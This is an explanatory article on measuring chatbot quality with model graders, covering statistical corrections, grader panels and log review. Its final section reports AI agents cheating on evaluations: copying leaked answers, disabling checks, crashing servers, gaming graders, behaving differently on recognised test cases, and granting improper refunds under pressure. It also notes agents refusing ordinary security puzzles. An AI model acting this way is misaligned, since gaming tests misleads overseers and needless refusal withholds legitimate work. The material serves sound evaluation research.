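These results come from one small model and ten original answers per language, which is far too little data to rank languages. The study is better evidence that a grader's accuracy in one language doesn't carry over to another. Norman and colleagues' much larger study can't test this because it used only English. KC also reports a 23-point gap in overall reliability between Hindi and Swahili, but the published scores of 0.714 and 0.550 differ by 16 points, which is a relative drop of 23%.

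The shop translates some of its questions into Polish. If the grader passes a smaller share of the Polish replies, either the chatbot or the grader could be at fault. A Polish speaker would have to label a sample of replies to find out which.

### Replacing the grader

Providers retire old models and release new ones, so the shop will eventually have to change its grader. Two graders can be equally accurate and still produce very different scores. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 replies are acceptable. One grader passes all the good replies but also passes 150 of the 300 bad ones. Another catches every bad reply but wrongly fails 150 good ones. Each makes 150 mistakes, but the first passes 95% of the replies and the second passes 85%.

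| | Wrong grades | Accuracy | Chatbot's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader | 150 | 95% | 95% |
| Strict grader | 150 | 95% | 85% |

If a shop switched from the lenient grader to the strict one, its chatbot's score would fall by 10 points even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

Yang, Hou and Yang tested whether upgrading a grader reliably makes it more accurate. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, using four sets of human judgments. Of the 18 steps from one model to the next, only two improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Both were steps from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up, which raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar and also raised it on a sample from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. None of the nine MiniMax steps made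 a significant difference.

The best grader also depended on the data. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with 90%, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM (a broad set of paired answers) with 86%, and mimo-v2-pro on the Arena sample with 74%. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was no better than the smallest.

These results cover two families of models, and switching between more distant generations could make a bigger difference. Still, they show that a model being newer is a poor reason to skip a fresh check against human labels. Before replacing its grader, the shop should have the old and new models grade the same stored replies. If the score changes, the shop can read the replies on which they disagree to see which grader is stricter, and on what.

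### When several verdicts are defensible

So far, accuracy has meant agreement with a correct label, but some outputs have no single correct label. Suppose the shop also asks whether each reply is courteous, and the chatbot writes, "You're outside the refund window. Store credit is available." One employee may find this efficient and another may find it cold. A third may think either verdict is reasonable, but the form allows only "yes" or "no".

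In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that forcing raters to choose one verdict discards information that a tester needs. For example, ten employees might all think both verdicts on a reply are defensible, and split five to five when they have to choose. On another reply, five might firmly say yes and five firmly say no. The recorded labels are identical, so no later calculation can recover the difference.

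Their alternative is to ask people and graders for a *response set*, meaning every verdict they consider reasonable. The tester then decides how to treat replies that contain more than one verdict. One company filtering toxic comments might remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic, while another might remove only the clear cases.

The choice between forced-choice labels and response sets affected which grader ranked best. Across 11 rating tasks and eight models, graders chosen with forced-choice labels performed up to 30% worse than those chosen with response sets. In a toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second to last under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first under response sets.

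The toxicity result depends on an assumption. In an earlier version of the study, human raters could choose "very toxic", "toxic" or a combined option for "not toxic" and "hard to say". The researchers had to assume what share of those who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic". If the share was 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 remained the best of five graders at deciding which comments to remove. If it was 30% or more, Mistral Small was better. The study is therefore stronger evidence for collecting response sets than for preferring either model, both of which are now old.

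Guerdan and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for testers who can rewrite the question, which is to add a "maybe" option with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. This preserves the information. The shop could also define courtesy more precisely, for instance by requiring an apology whenever the chatbot declines a refund. That makes agreement easier, though it may leave out some of what customers mean by courtesy.

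Disagreement among people also limits the kappa a grader can be expected to reach. In Yang, Hou and Yang's tests, the best grader on PandaLM had a kappa of 0.75, well below the 0.92 that people reached. On a set of technical support answers, the best grader reached 0.62 and people only 0.56. A consistent grader can match the group's verdict more often than its members do, because individual people make occasional slips and have their own standards. The grader's higher kappa therefore doesn't mean that it understood the answers better than people did.

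### Separating noise from bias

A low kappa shows that a model grader and human graders disagree, but not why. The model's grades may vary erratically between runs, or the model may be consistently stricter. Averaging repeated runs helps only with erratic grades.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present the UK AI Security Institute's statistical framework for telling these apart. The idea is to treat each grade as the result of several influences and estimate them together. For pass/fail grades from staff and a model on two chatbots, a simple version would be

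log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(chatbot) + β₃(grader, chatbot)

Here p is the chance of a pass and β₀ is the overall level. β₁ is each grader's general leniency, β₂ is the difference in quality between the chatbots, and β₃ shows whether a particular grader favours a particular chatbot. The tester can add terms for the length of the reply or the question it answers. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term.

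Suppose staff pass 90% of both chatbots' replies. If the model grader passes 94% of both, it is lenient, but the shop can still use it to compare the chatbots. If it passes 94% of one chatbot's replies and 90% of the other's, the comparison is biased towards the first. In the equation, β₁ measures leniency and β₃ measures favouritism, while kappa combines the two in one figure.

In one of the paper's examples, people and model graders agree less than chance would predict. The statistical model shows that people gave consistently higher scores, but that disagreement about particular questions was small. Once Dubois and colleagues remove the difference in leniency, estimated agreement rises substantially. All of their examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how often real graders have each fault. The method also needs people and graders to mark some of the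 same replies. It treats the human scores as the standard, so if the staff share a misunderstanding of the policy, a correct grader will appear biased.

### Must a grader be able to do the task?

Current graders are most accurate when one answer is clearly right. On JudgeBench, which covers mathematics and programming among other subjects, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both agreed with the labels about 96% of the time. GPT-5 similarly scored 97% on programming tests. Graders do less well when the judgment depends on people's preferences, when two answers are equally good, or when the rubric leaves room for interpretation.

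When a grader has no reference answer, being good at the task seems to help a lot. On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, which depends more on taste, it stayed at about 0.45 for all three models. This evidence is indirect, because later models differ in many ways and Norman and colleagues did not test whether each grader could solve the problems it marked.

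A model that is able to solve a problem can still misgrade answers to it, as GPT-5's mistakes with its own code show. Graders also don't always need this ability. One that can't solve an equation may still be able to check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation, and one that has the official answer, as in Lin's exam experiment, only has to compare the two answers.

Even with the policy in its prompt, the shop's grader still has to apply it, which includes counting the days between the purchase and the question. The shop can have code count the days instead and add "purchased 40 days ago" to the grading prompt.

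## Correcting scores for the grader's mistakes

Suppose 60 of the shop's 3,000 replies break the refund policy, a true failure rate of 2%. The model grader flags 54 of them, so its *sensitivity*, the share of true failures it flags, is 0.90. Its *specificity*, the share of acceptable replies it passes, is 0.95, so it also flags 5% of the 2,940 acceptable replies, or 147. The report shows 201 flags, only 27% of them correct, and a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

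This grader labels 94.9% of replies correctly, but its false flags outnumber its correct ones. Good replies outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on good replies produces more flags than all the real failures do.

### False flags at low failure rates

The problem gets worse as the chatbot gets better. The same grader would give these results at other failure rates:

| True failure rate | Share of replies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
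|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% |

If the shop cut its failure rate by three-quarters, from 2% to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 6.7% to 5.4%.

The shop can estimate the failure rate by subtracting the expected number of false flags from the total, without knowing which ones they are. But if it wants to give staff a list of replies to fix, it has to find and remove the false flags.

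### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists estimate how common a disease is from tests that make mistakes, and in 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this. Let π be the true failure rate, r the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from true failures that the grader catches and from good replies that it wrongly fails:

r = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

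Solving for π gives

π = (r + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For the shop, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 2%, which is the true rate.

The correction can raise or lower the measured failure rate. With this grader, false flags and missed failures cancel out when a third of the replies are bad. The raw figure overstates failures below that rate and understates them above it.

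The formula is exact only if the shop knows the grader's error rates, and small mistakes in the specificity matter a great deal:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | 4.3% |
| 0.95 | 2.0% |
| 0.93 | −0.4% |

The shop has to estimate specificity from replies that people have labelled. If staff label 200 random replies, about 196 will be acceptable, and the estimate will have a margin of error of about 3 points, which is wide enough to cover all three rows of the table.

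The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags replies at random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting it with every corrected score, because the correction divides any error in the numerator by the index. A one-point error in the flagged rate becomes 1.2 points with the shop's index of 0.85, and 3.3 points with an index of 0.3.

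When the corrected failure rate is negative, testers usually replace it with zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and allows those rates to differ between kinds of output. Some human labels are still necessary. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines graders that compare pairs of replies and concludes that the comparisons alone provide no information about how much of a preference reflects quality rather than bias. For example, if a grader prefers longer replies, testers can't tell from its verdicts alone whether the longer ones were better.

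### Reporting a corrected score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend publishing the Rogan–Gladen estimate with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the grader. They work with the rate of correct answers, so their sensitivity is the shop's specificity. In the shop's terms, the variance is approximately

Var(π) = [r(1 − r) ÷ n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₁ + π² Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₂] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

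Here n is the number of replies that only the grader has marked, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of good and bad replies that staff have labelled. Having the grader mark more replies shrinks only the first term. With 3,000 graded replies and 200 labels, the second term makes up almost nine tenths of the sum in the brackets, so labelling more good replies improves the estimate most.

The result is 2% with a margin of 3.7 points. If staff ignored the grader and just counted the failures among their 200 labelled replies, the margin would be about 1.9 points. The 3,000 automatic grades have made the estimate worse. (Allowing for the grouping of replies by question would widen these margins.)

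Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. If the grader is equally accurate on good and bad replies and automatic grades are unlimited, the grader has to be right more than 85% of the time when half the replies are failures, and more than 98% of the time when 2% are.

The researchers tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini grading the replies of six models. They used a tenth of the human votes for calibration and repeated the test with 100 random splits. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of cases, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven graders they checked was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone on this data, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

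Choosing the calibration replies deliberately can narrow wide intervals. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad replies as a pilot, then dividing the remaining labels between good and bad replies according to the grader's error rates and the raw score. In simulations with 200 labels, this gave shorter intervals than an even split. For a chatbot that rarely fails, most of the labels should go to good replies.

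### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to correct the grader's average score without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The method subtracts people's average score from the grader's on a labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the grader's average on the unlabelled outputs.

Suppose staff label 300 of the 3,000 replies, chosen at random, and find six failures, or 2.0%. The grader flags 20 of the same 300, or 6.7%: five of the real failures and 15 good replies. It therefore overstates the failure rate by (20 − 6) ÷ 300, or 4.7 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this difference the *rectifier*. On the other 2,700 replies, the grader flags 181, again 6.7%, so the corrected rate is 6.7% − 4.7% = 2.0%.

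The margin of error comes from both samples:

1.96 × √(variance of (grader − staff) ÷ 300 + variance of grader ÷ 2,700)

The first variance is small when the grader and staff mostly agree, so a good grader can make the interval narrower than human labels alone would. But here the grader disagrees with staff on 16 replies, and only six replies in total are failures. The margin is 2.7 points, compared with 1.6 for the 300 human labels alone.

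A later version, PPI++, fixes this with a weight λ:

estimate = staff's rate + λ × (grader's rate on unlabelled replies − grader's rate on labelled replies)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the grader's results. The tester calculates the best weight, about 0.22 in this example, from the labelled sample. The grader's results then help correct for chance differences between the labelled sample and the unlabelled replies. If the grader flagged noticeably more of the unlabelled replies than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample would probably contain too few failures, and the estimate would rise a little.

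Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived variance formulas that allow a direct comparison. These are the margins for 300 labelled and 2,700 unlabelled replies, with the shop's grader:

| Method | Margin when 2% fail | Margin when 30% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.1 points | 3.9 points |
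| Prediction-powered inference | 2.7 points | 3.4 points |
| PPI++ | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |

Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also proved that, under their assumptions, no method is more precise for pass/fail grades than PPI++ with the best weight. One assumption is that the labelled replies are a random sample of the replies under test.

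Old labels break that assumption, which is the best argument for Rogan–Gladen. Suppose the shop labelled its sample last spring, when the chatbot failed 10% of the time. The grader flagged 13.5% of those replies, so the rectifier was 3.5 points. Subtracting it from today's 6.7% gives 3.2%, which is too high. Rogan–Gladen would still give 2% if the grader's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. A shop with fresh random labels should therefore use PPI++, and one with only old labels should use Rogan–Gladen.

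### The limit on saving human labels

At a 2% failure rate, 300 labels with PPI++ are worth about as much as 360 to 380 without it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such modest gains are unavoidable in many cases.

They consider pass/fail scores, a random sample with both human and model verdicts, and any number of further model verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the model's verdicts and the true ones, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

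1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

They then proved that ρ² is at most one half whenever the grader agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tested system passes. In that case the multiplier is at most 2, so even the best possible method, with unlimited automatic grades, saves at most half the human labels.

The shop meets this condition because its grader is right on 94.9% of replies and its chatbot on 98%. The grader makes more mistakes than the chatbot, so most of the variation in its verdicts comes from its own errors. The shop's actual ceiling is lower than 2, at 1.3, because ρ² is about 0.23. At that ceiling, 300 labels can never be worth more than about 390.

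If the chatbot failed 30% of the time, the condition would no longer hold, and 300 human labels combined with the same grader could be as informative as more than 1,000 human labels alone. Model grading saves the most human work on systems that still fail often.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench. The multiplier stayed below 2 except when the strongest models of the time graded Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below 2, even when the grader was somewhat better than the model it graded. Having the grader output its uncertainty as a probability helped slightly, but not enough to change the conclusion for the best models.

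The theorem compares how well the grader grades with how well the tested system performs, so it doesn't apply where checking is much easier than doing. For example, a grader with the refund policy and the number of days since purchase in its prompt might be right far more often than the chatbot. If a grader makes half as many mistakes as the tested system, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. The theorem also assumes that testers choose the labelled outputs at random, so the ceiling may not hold if they choose them another way. All these models are now old, but newer graders help only to the extent that they have improved more than the systems they grade.

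Dorner and colleagues also show that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any savings. If 2% of the shop's replies are failures, a grader that flagged 2% at random would grade 96% of all replies correctly and report the right failure rate, but its flags couldn't reduce the number of human labels the shop needs.

### Comparing two chatbots

Measuring the grader's error rates once and reusing them saves the expense of labelling a new sample for every chatbot. This is safe only if those rates are the same for each chatbot.

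Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot with one that fails half as often, 1% of the time instead of 2%. The new chatbot writes longer explanations, which the grader is more likely to flag by mistake, so the grader's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93. The grader now flags 7.8% of replies. If the shop corrects this figure with the old error rates, it gets a failure rate of 3.3% and wrongly concludes that the new chatbot fails more often than the old one.

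Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and other models graded the answers. With Mistral Large as the grader on biology questions, Youden's index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. On mathematics the indices were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40, and the correction worked better.

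In simulations, a shared correction could be less accurate than no correction, while PPI++ with separate labels for each model remained reliable. Fiedler therefore advises testers to estimate Youden's index for each system before sharing a correction. The confidence interval for the difference between systems must include zero, but this doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because a small sample can easily miss a difference.

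A weak grader can distort a ranking even more when nobody corrects its scores. Dorner and colleagues describe a grader that answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks other models by its own answers. If every model it grades is right whenever the grader is right, the models differ only on questions the grader gets wrong. On those questions it marks each correct answer as a mistake, so better models get lower scores. Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly, but when Llama-3-70B graded the ten best models on MMLU, it put them badly out of order, even though it answered 79% of the questions correctly.

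### Choosing which replies people should label

Random samples are simple and fair, but if a chatbot fails 2% of the time, staff who label 300 replies will see only about six failures. Choosing replies more carefully can help, and the best way to choose them depends on what the shop wants to estimate.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects outputs for estimating how well a grader agrees with people. Several other models first score every output, which costs little. The software calculates how closely the grader agrees with those models over the whole set, then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which that agreement is closest to the overall figure. People label only this subset. The idea is that a subset typical of how the grader compares with other models will also be typical of how it compares with people.

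The researchers tested this method with five graders on 15 sets of human ratings, including medical texts, news summaries and stories. Compared with random subsets of the same size, the method reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7%, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In one medical example, 25 labels gave the same accuracy as 50, which would save $1,042 if an expert charged $500 an hour and spent five minutes on each label.

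The gain is an average over many attempts, and Metric Match beat a random subset in only 53.8% of them. With 50 labels, its advantage nearly disappeared. The gain also depends on the other models disagreeing with the grader in roughly the same places as people do. If all the models, including the grader, misread the start of the 30-day period, comparing them won't reveal that mistake. The human ratings used scales with several levels, so the results may not carry over to the shop's pass/fail grades.

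Metric Match doesn't estimate the failure rate. The shop can do that more simply by having staff read all 201 flagged replies, which would take two to three hours at 30 seconds to a minute each. Staff would rule out the false flags and confirm 54 real failures, so the failure rate among these 3,000 replies is at least 1.8%.

Any remaining failures are among the 2,799 replies that the grader passed. If staff read 300 of those at random and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1%, or 28 missed failures. The overall failure rate is then between 1.8% and 2.7%. If staff instead labelled the same number of replies, 501, chosen at random from all 3,000, the range would be about 0.9% to 3.1%. If the grader missed six failures, the shop has a roughly even chance of finding none of them in its sample of 300. If it finds one, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to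 about 3.3%, and the shop has a real example of what its grader overlooks.

### Panels of graders

Another way to reduce mistakes is to ask several graders and combine their verdicts. With three graders that have the shop's error rates and make their mistakes independently, the result depends heavily on the rule for combining them:

| A reply fails if | Real failures flagged (of 60) | Good replies flagged (of 2,940) |
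|---|---|---|
| One grader, used alone, fails it | 54 | 147 |
| All three fail it | 44 | Fewer than 1 |
| At least two fail it | 58 | 21 |
| Any of the three fails it | 60 | 419 |

Flagging a reply only when every grader agrees that it failed produces fewer false flags but misses more failures. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests the opposite rule on database queries written by models, where a query is accepted only if every grader passes it. That rule suits cases where a missed fault is worse than a false alarm.

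The majority rule looks best here, but only because of the assumption of independence. If the three graders always made the same mistakes, every row would read 54 and 147. For k graders with equal variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k

This is the design effect from the shop's groups of variants, applied to graders. A panel of k graders is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent graders. That number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many graders the shop adds.

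Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent graders

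The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. In two further sets of items and on RewardBench, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a tester needs human labels to know which model is best. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If equally accurate graders made errors independently, they would be wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous cases.

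Using models from different developers didn't help much. Models from the same company were only slightly more alike in their errors than models from different companies, and the pair with the most similar errors was Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Excluding one method that gave unstable results, more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent graders.

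Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a model may look wrong for having a defensible opinion. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent graders. The tasks were all simple choices, so panels might do better or worse at grading long replies.

Errors are usually even more correlated between repeated runs of one model. Yang, Hou and Yang found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between runs of MiniMax models on LLMBar, and of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.7, five runs are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with a single run, 47.5% with three runs voting and 48.2% with five.

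### MagicSchool's 21 graders

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had to deal with a large number of false flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks replies with 21 model graders, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as unsafe advice, flattery or a mathematical error. Analysts review the flagged replies, which are not blocked, and decide whether the product needs to change.

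Over six months, the graders made 2.5 million checks and flagged 140,000 failures. A second model disagreed with 94% of the flags. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate before they could tell that only the grading had changed.

The company ran many of the graders up to five times on each reply and sent the reply to the main queue only if it failed every run. The software stopped as soon as the reply passed a run, so most replies needed only one. The company also chose the best model for each grader separately and rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear, substantial failures counted. Under the old flattery rubric, for instance, any reply with three phrases of praise close together failed, including specific and deserved encouragement from teachers' tools. Under the new one, a reply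 fails only if unearned praise dominates the whole reply.

The team measured the effect on 2,482 artificial test cases, each of which went to all 21 graders.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were right | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The graders raised a false flag in about one in 13 checks before the changes and about one in 1,200 afterwards. Real failures were so rare that the false-flag rate had to be this low for half the flags to point to real failures.

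A grader that never flags anything would have no false flags, so Rohlfs and colleagues built a second set of 570 severe failures. The new graders caught all of them. The old ones had caught between 73% and 100%, and eight of the 21 graders improved.

The severe failures were synthetic, and the team had dropped any borderline case. The graders caught every one, which shows that they still respond to blatant violations, but this result doesn't measure how many ordinary failures they now miss. Some graders were tested on very few cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Some of the models that wrote the failures also served as graders, which may have made those failures easier for them to recognize.

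The rise from 0.6% to 48.9% probably overstates the improvement as well. The team adjusted the graders on the same 2,482 cases that it used to measure them, so new cases might produce more false flags. It used fixed rules to dismiss many of the old flags but read all 88 of the new ones, so it may have missed some real failures among the old flags. It also made the three changes together, so the results don't show how much the repeated runs contributed. Still, the drop from 3,978 false flags to 45 is too large for these problems to explain fully.

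The approach didn't work for five other graders, which checked whether replies followed long and varied instructions. They still flagged between 2% and 21% of cases. Rohlfs and colleagues now think writing a separate grader for each instruction that matters would be better.

The shop could copy the unanimous rule for its staff's queue, but it should test the rule on real failures. It could start with the 54 that staff confirmed by reading the flags, but the old grader caught all of those. Customer complaints are a better source because they include failures that the grader passed.

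## When the tested model exploits or recognises the test

A chatbot's score can be too high even when the sample is large and the grader makes few mistakes on ordinary replies. The model may have had access to the answers, it may satisfy the grader without doing the task, or it may recognise the test and behave differently than it would with customers. These errors are systematic, so running more trials doesn't expose them and the margin of error doesn't include them.

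| Problem | How it could happen to the shop | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers, or *contamination* | Staff save the 200 questions and their criteria among the help pages that the chatbot searches, and it copies from them | The test cases, which no longer show whether the chatbot can apply the policy |
| *Grader gaming* | The chatbot pastes the whole refund policy into every reply, and the grader passes it because the right rule is in there somewhere | The grader |
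| *Evaluation awareness* | Every simulated order number starts with "TEST", and the chatbot refuses pushy customers with those numbers but gives in to real ones | The scenarios, which no longer stand in for real use |

A chatbot can exploit a test without scheming to do so. If a grader overrates long replies and developers keep whichever instructions raise the score, they may unintentionally produce a chatbot that exploits the grader's bias.

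### What CAISI found in its own logs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the logs of its past tests for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers implemented it, which makes the result invalid. They divide it into solution contamination, where the model finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming.

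| Benchmark | What some models did | Category | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Consulted newer versions of the code | Contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled some of the checks | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the target server without using the flaw in question | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

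All four figures are lower bounds. They are shares of logs, so their effect on a score depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent appears to solve 20% of the tasks, but 4.8 percentage points come from crashing the server, nearly a quarter of its successes are false. An agent that solved 17% without exploits would rank below it despite solving more tasks.

Models cheat far more often when a shortcut is easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. In 57.1% of their verdicts, model graders decided that the agent's final solution exploited a shortcut. The rate was 70.7% on tasks with 100 rows of data and 47.9% on those with 100,000. These figures measure how often agents exploited planted shortcuts, whereas CAISI's measure how often agents cheated successfully on benchmarks without them.

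One response is to state the rules more clearly. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the old CVE-Bench instructions didn't require agents to use the specified flaw. The old instructions also banned looking up further information, although CAISI considered it legitimate to read the target program's source code, as a human researcher would. The new instructions correct both mistakes.

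Clear rules may not be enough to prevent cheating. In *BAITBENCH*, an instruction to produce valid results reduced cheating by only about six points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8.3 points more often with the instruction than without it. CAISI also recommends enforcing the rules by discarding runs that break them if there are only a few, or by having a model grader fail them automatically if violations are common.

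Testers can also remove the opportunity to exploit a test, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic. CAISI now runs its programming tests offline, but it lets agents in security tests install software and visit approved websites because those are normal parts of the work. Testers can instead add scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about. The shop could check that the reply tells the customer which rule applies to their purchase, which a pasted policy would not do.

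### Reading the whole log

A pass looks the same whether the agent solved the task or found the answer online. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that testers must examine what the agent did as well as the outcome. Some people object that a working shortcut is itself a sign of ability, but Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may stop working after a small change. For example, a chatbot that copies the shop's criteria shows skill at searching files, but next month's customers will ask questions that aren't in the file.

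Reading thousands of logs by hand takes too long, and spot checks easily miss rare cheating. In *transcript review*, a second model checks each full log against a rubric of known problems, and people verify a sample of its findings. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how the centre did this with three reviewer models. Each receives the log, including every tool call and its result, plus the original score and the intended solution. The rubric is specific to the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating and an "other" category for anything new.

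The reviewers report the type of cheating, a reason, a confidence from 1 to 10, and the numbers of the relevant messages so that a person can find the passage quickly. CAISI counted a case if the average confidence was at least 5.

CAISI deliberately began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search. Staff then read the flagged passages and narrowed the rubric. They found it easier to remove false alarms than to discover a kind of cheating the reviewers had never flagged. Reviewers also mistook legitimate solutions for cheating until CAISI gave them the intended solutions, much as the shop's grader needs the refund policy.

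Logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues studied 13 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and found faults in 25 of them, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. Without those 25 tasks, the models' average chance of succeeding at a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old, but a shop choosing between two chatbots would want to know about such a difference.

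### Who checks the reviewer?

A model that reviews logs can make mistakes like any other grader, and so can a second model used to check it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the task. They also say that testers should compare the reviewing model's verdicts with human labels, preferably on logs not used to write the rubric.

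Their airline study compared the models' judgements about which of the 50 tasks were faulty with the researchers' own verdicts, which served as the reference. An Amazon team had also checked the tasks by hand. *Precision* is the share of flags that were right, and *recall* is another name for sensitivity.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | Same verdict as the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
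| Amazon team | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 41 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 40 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 36 of 50 |

The models each missed only one or two faulty tasks, but one wrongly flagged nine tasks and the other twelve. They are therefore more useful for choosing what people should read than for giving the final verdict. The two human teams also disagreed on nine tasks, so human labels aren't a perfect reference. The researchers did their manual checks after an initial automated pass, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the models'.

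Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise keeping human raters unaware of the automatic reviewer's verdicts for this reason. The guide, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and other organizations, has seven steps: set a purpose, organize the logs, read some, narrow the question, build an automatic reviewer, validate it and use the results.

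In their worked example, agents did unexpectedly badly on security puzzles. The team read a few logs and found that some agents had refused the task, often calling it too dangerous. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals phrased in other ways, so the team built a model-based reviewer with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 labelled samples, it chose the right category 99.0% of the time. This is close to a best case, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and a single researcher supplied the labels.

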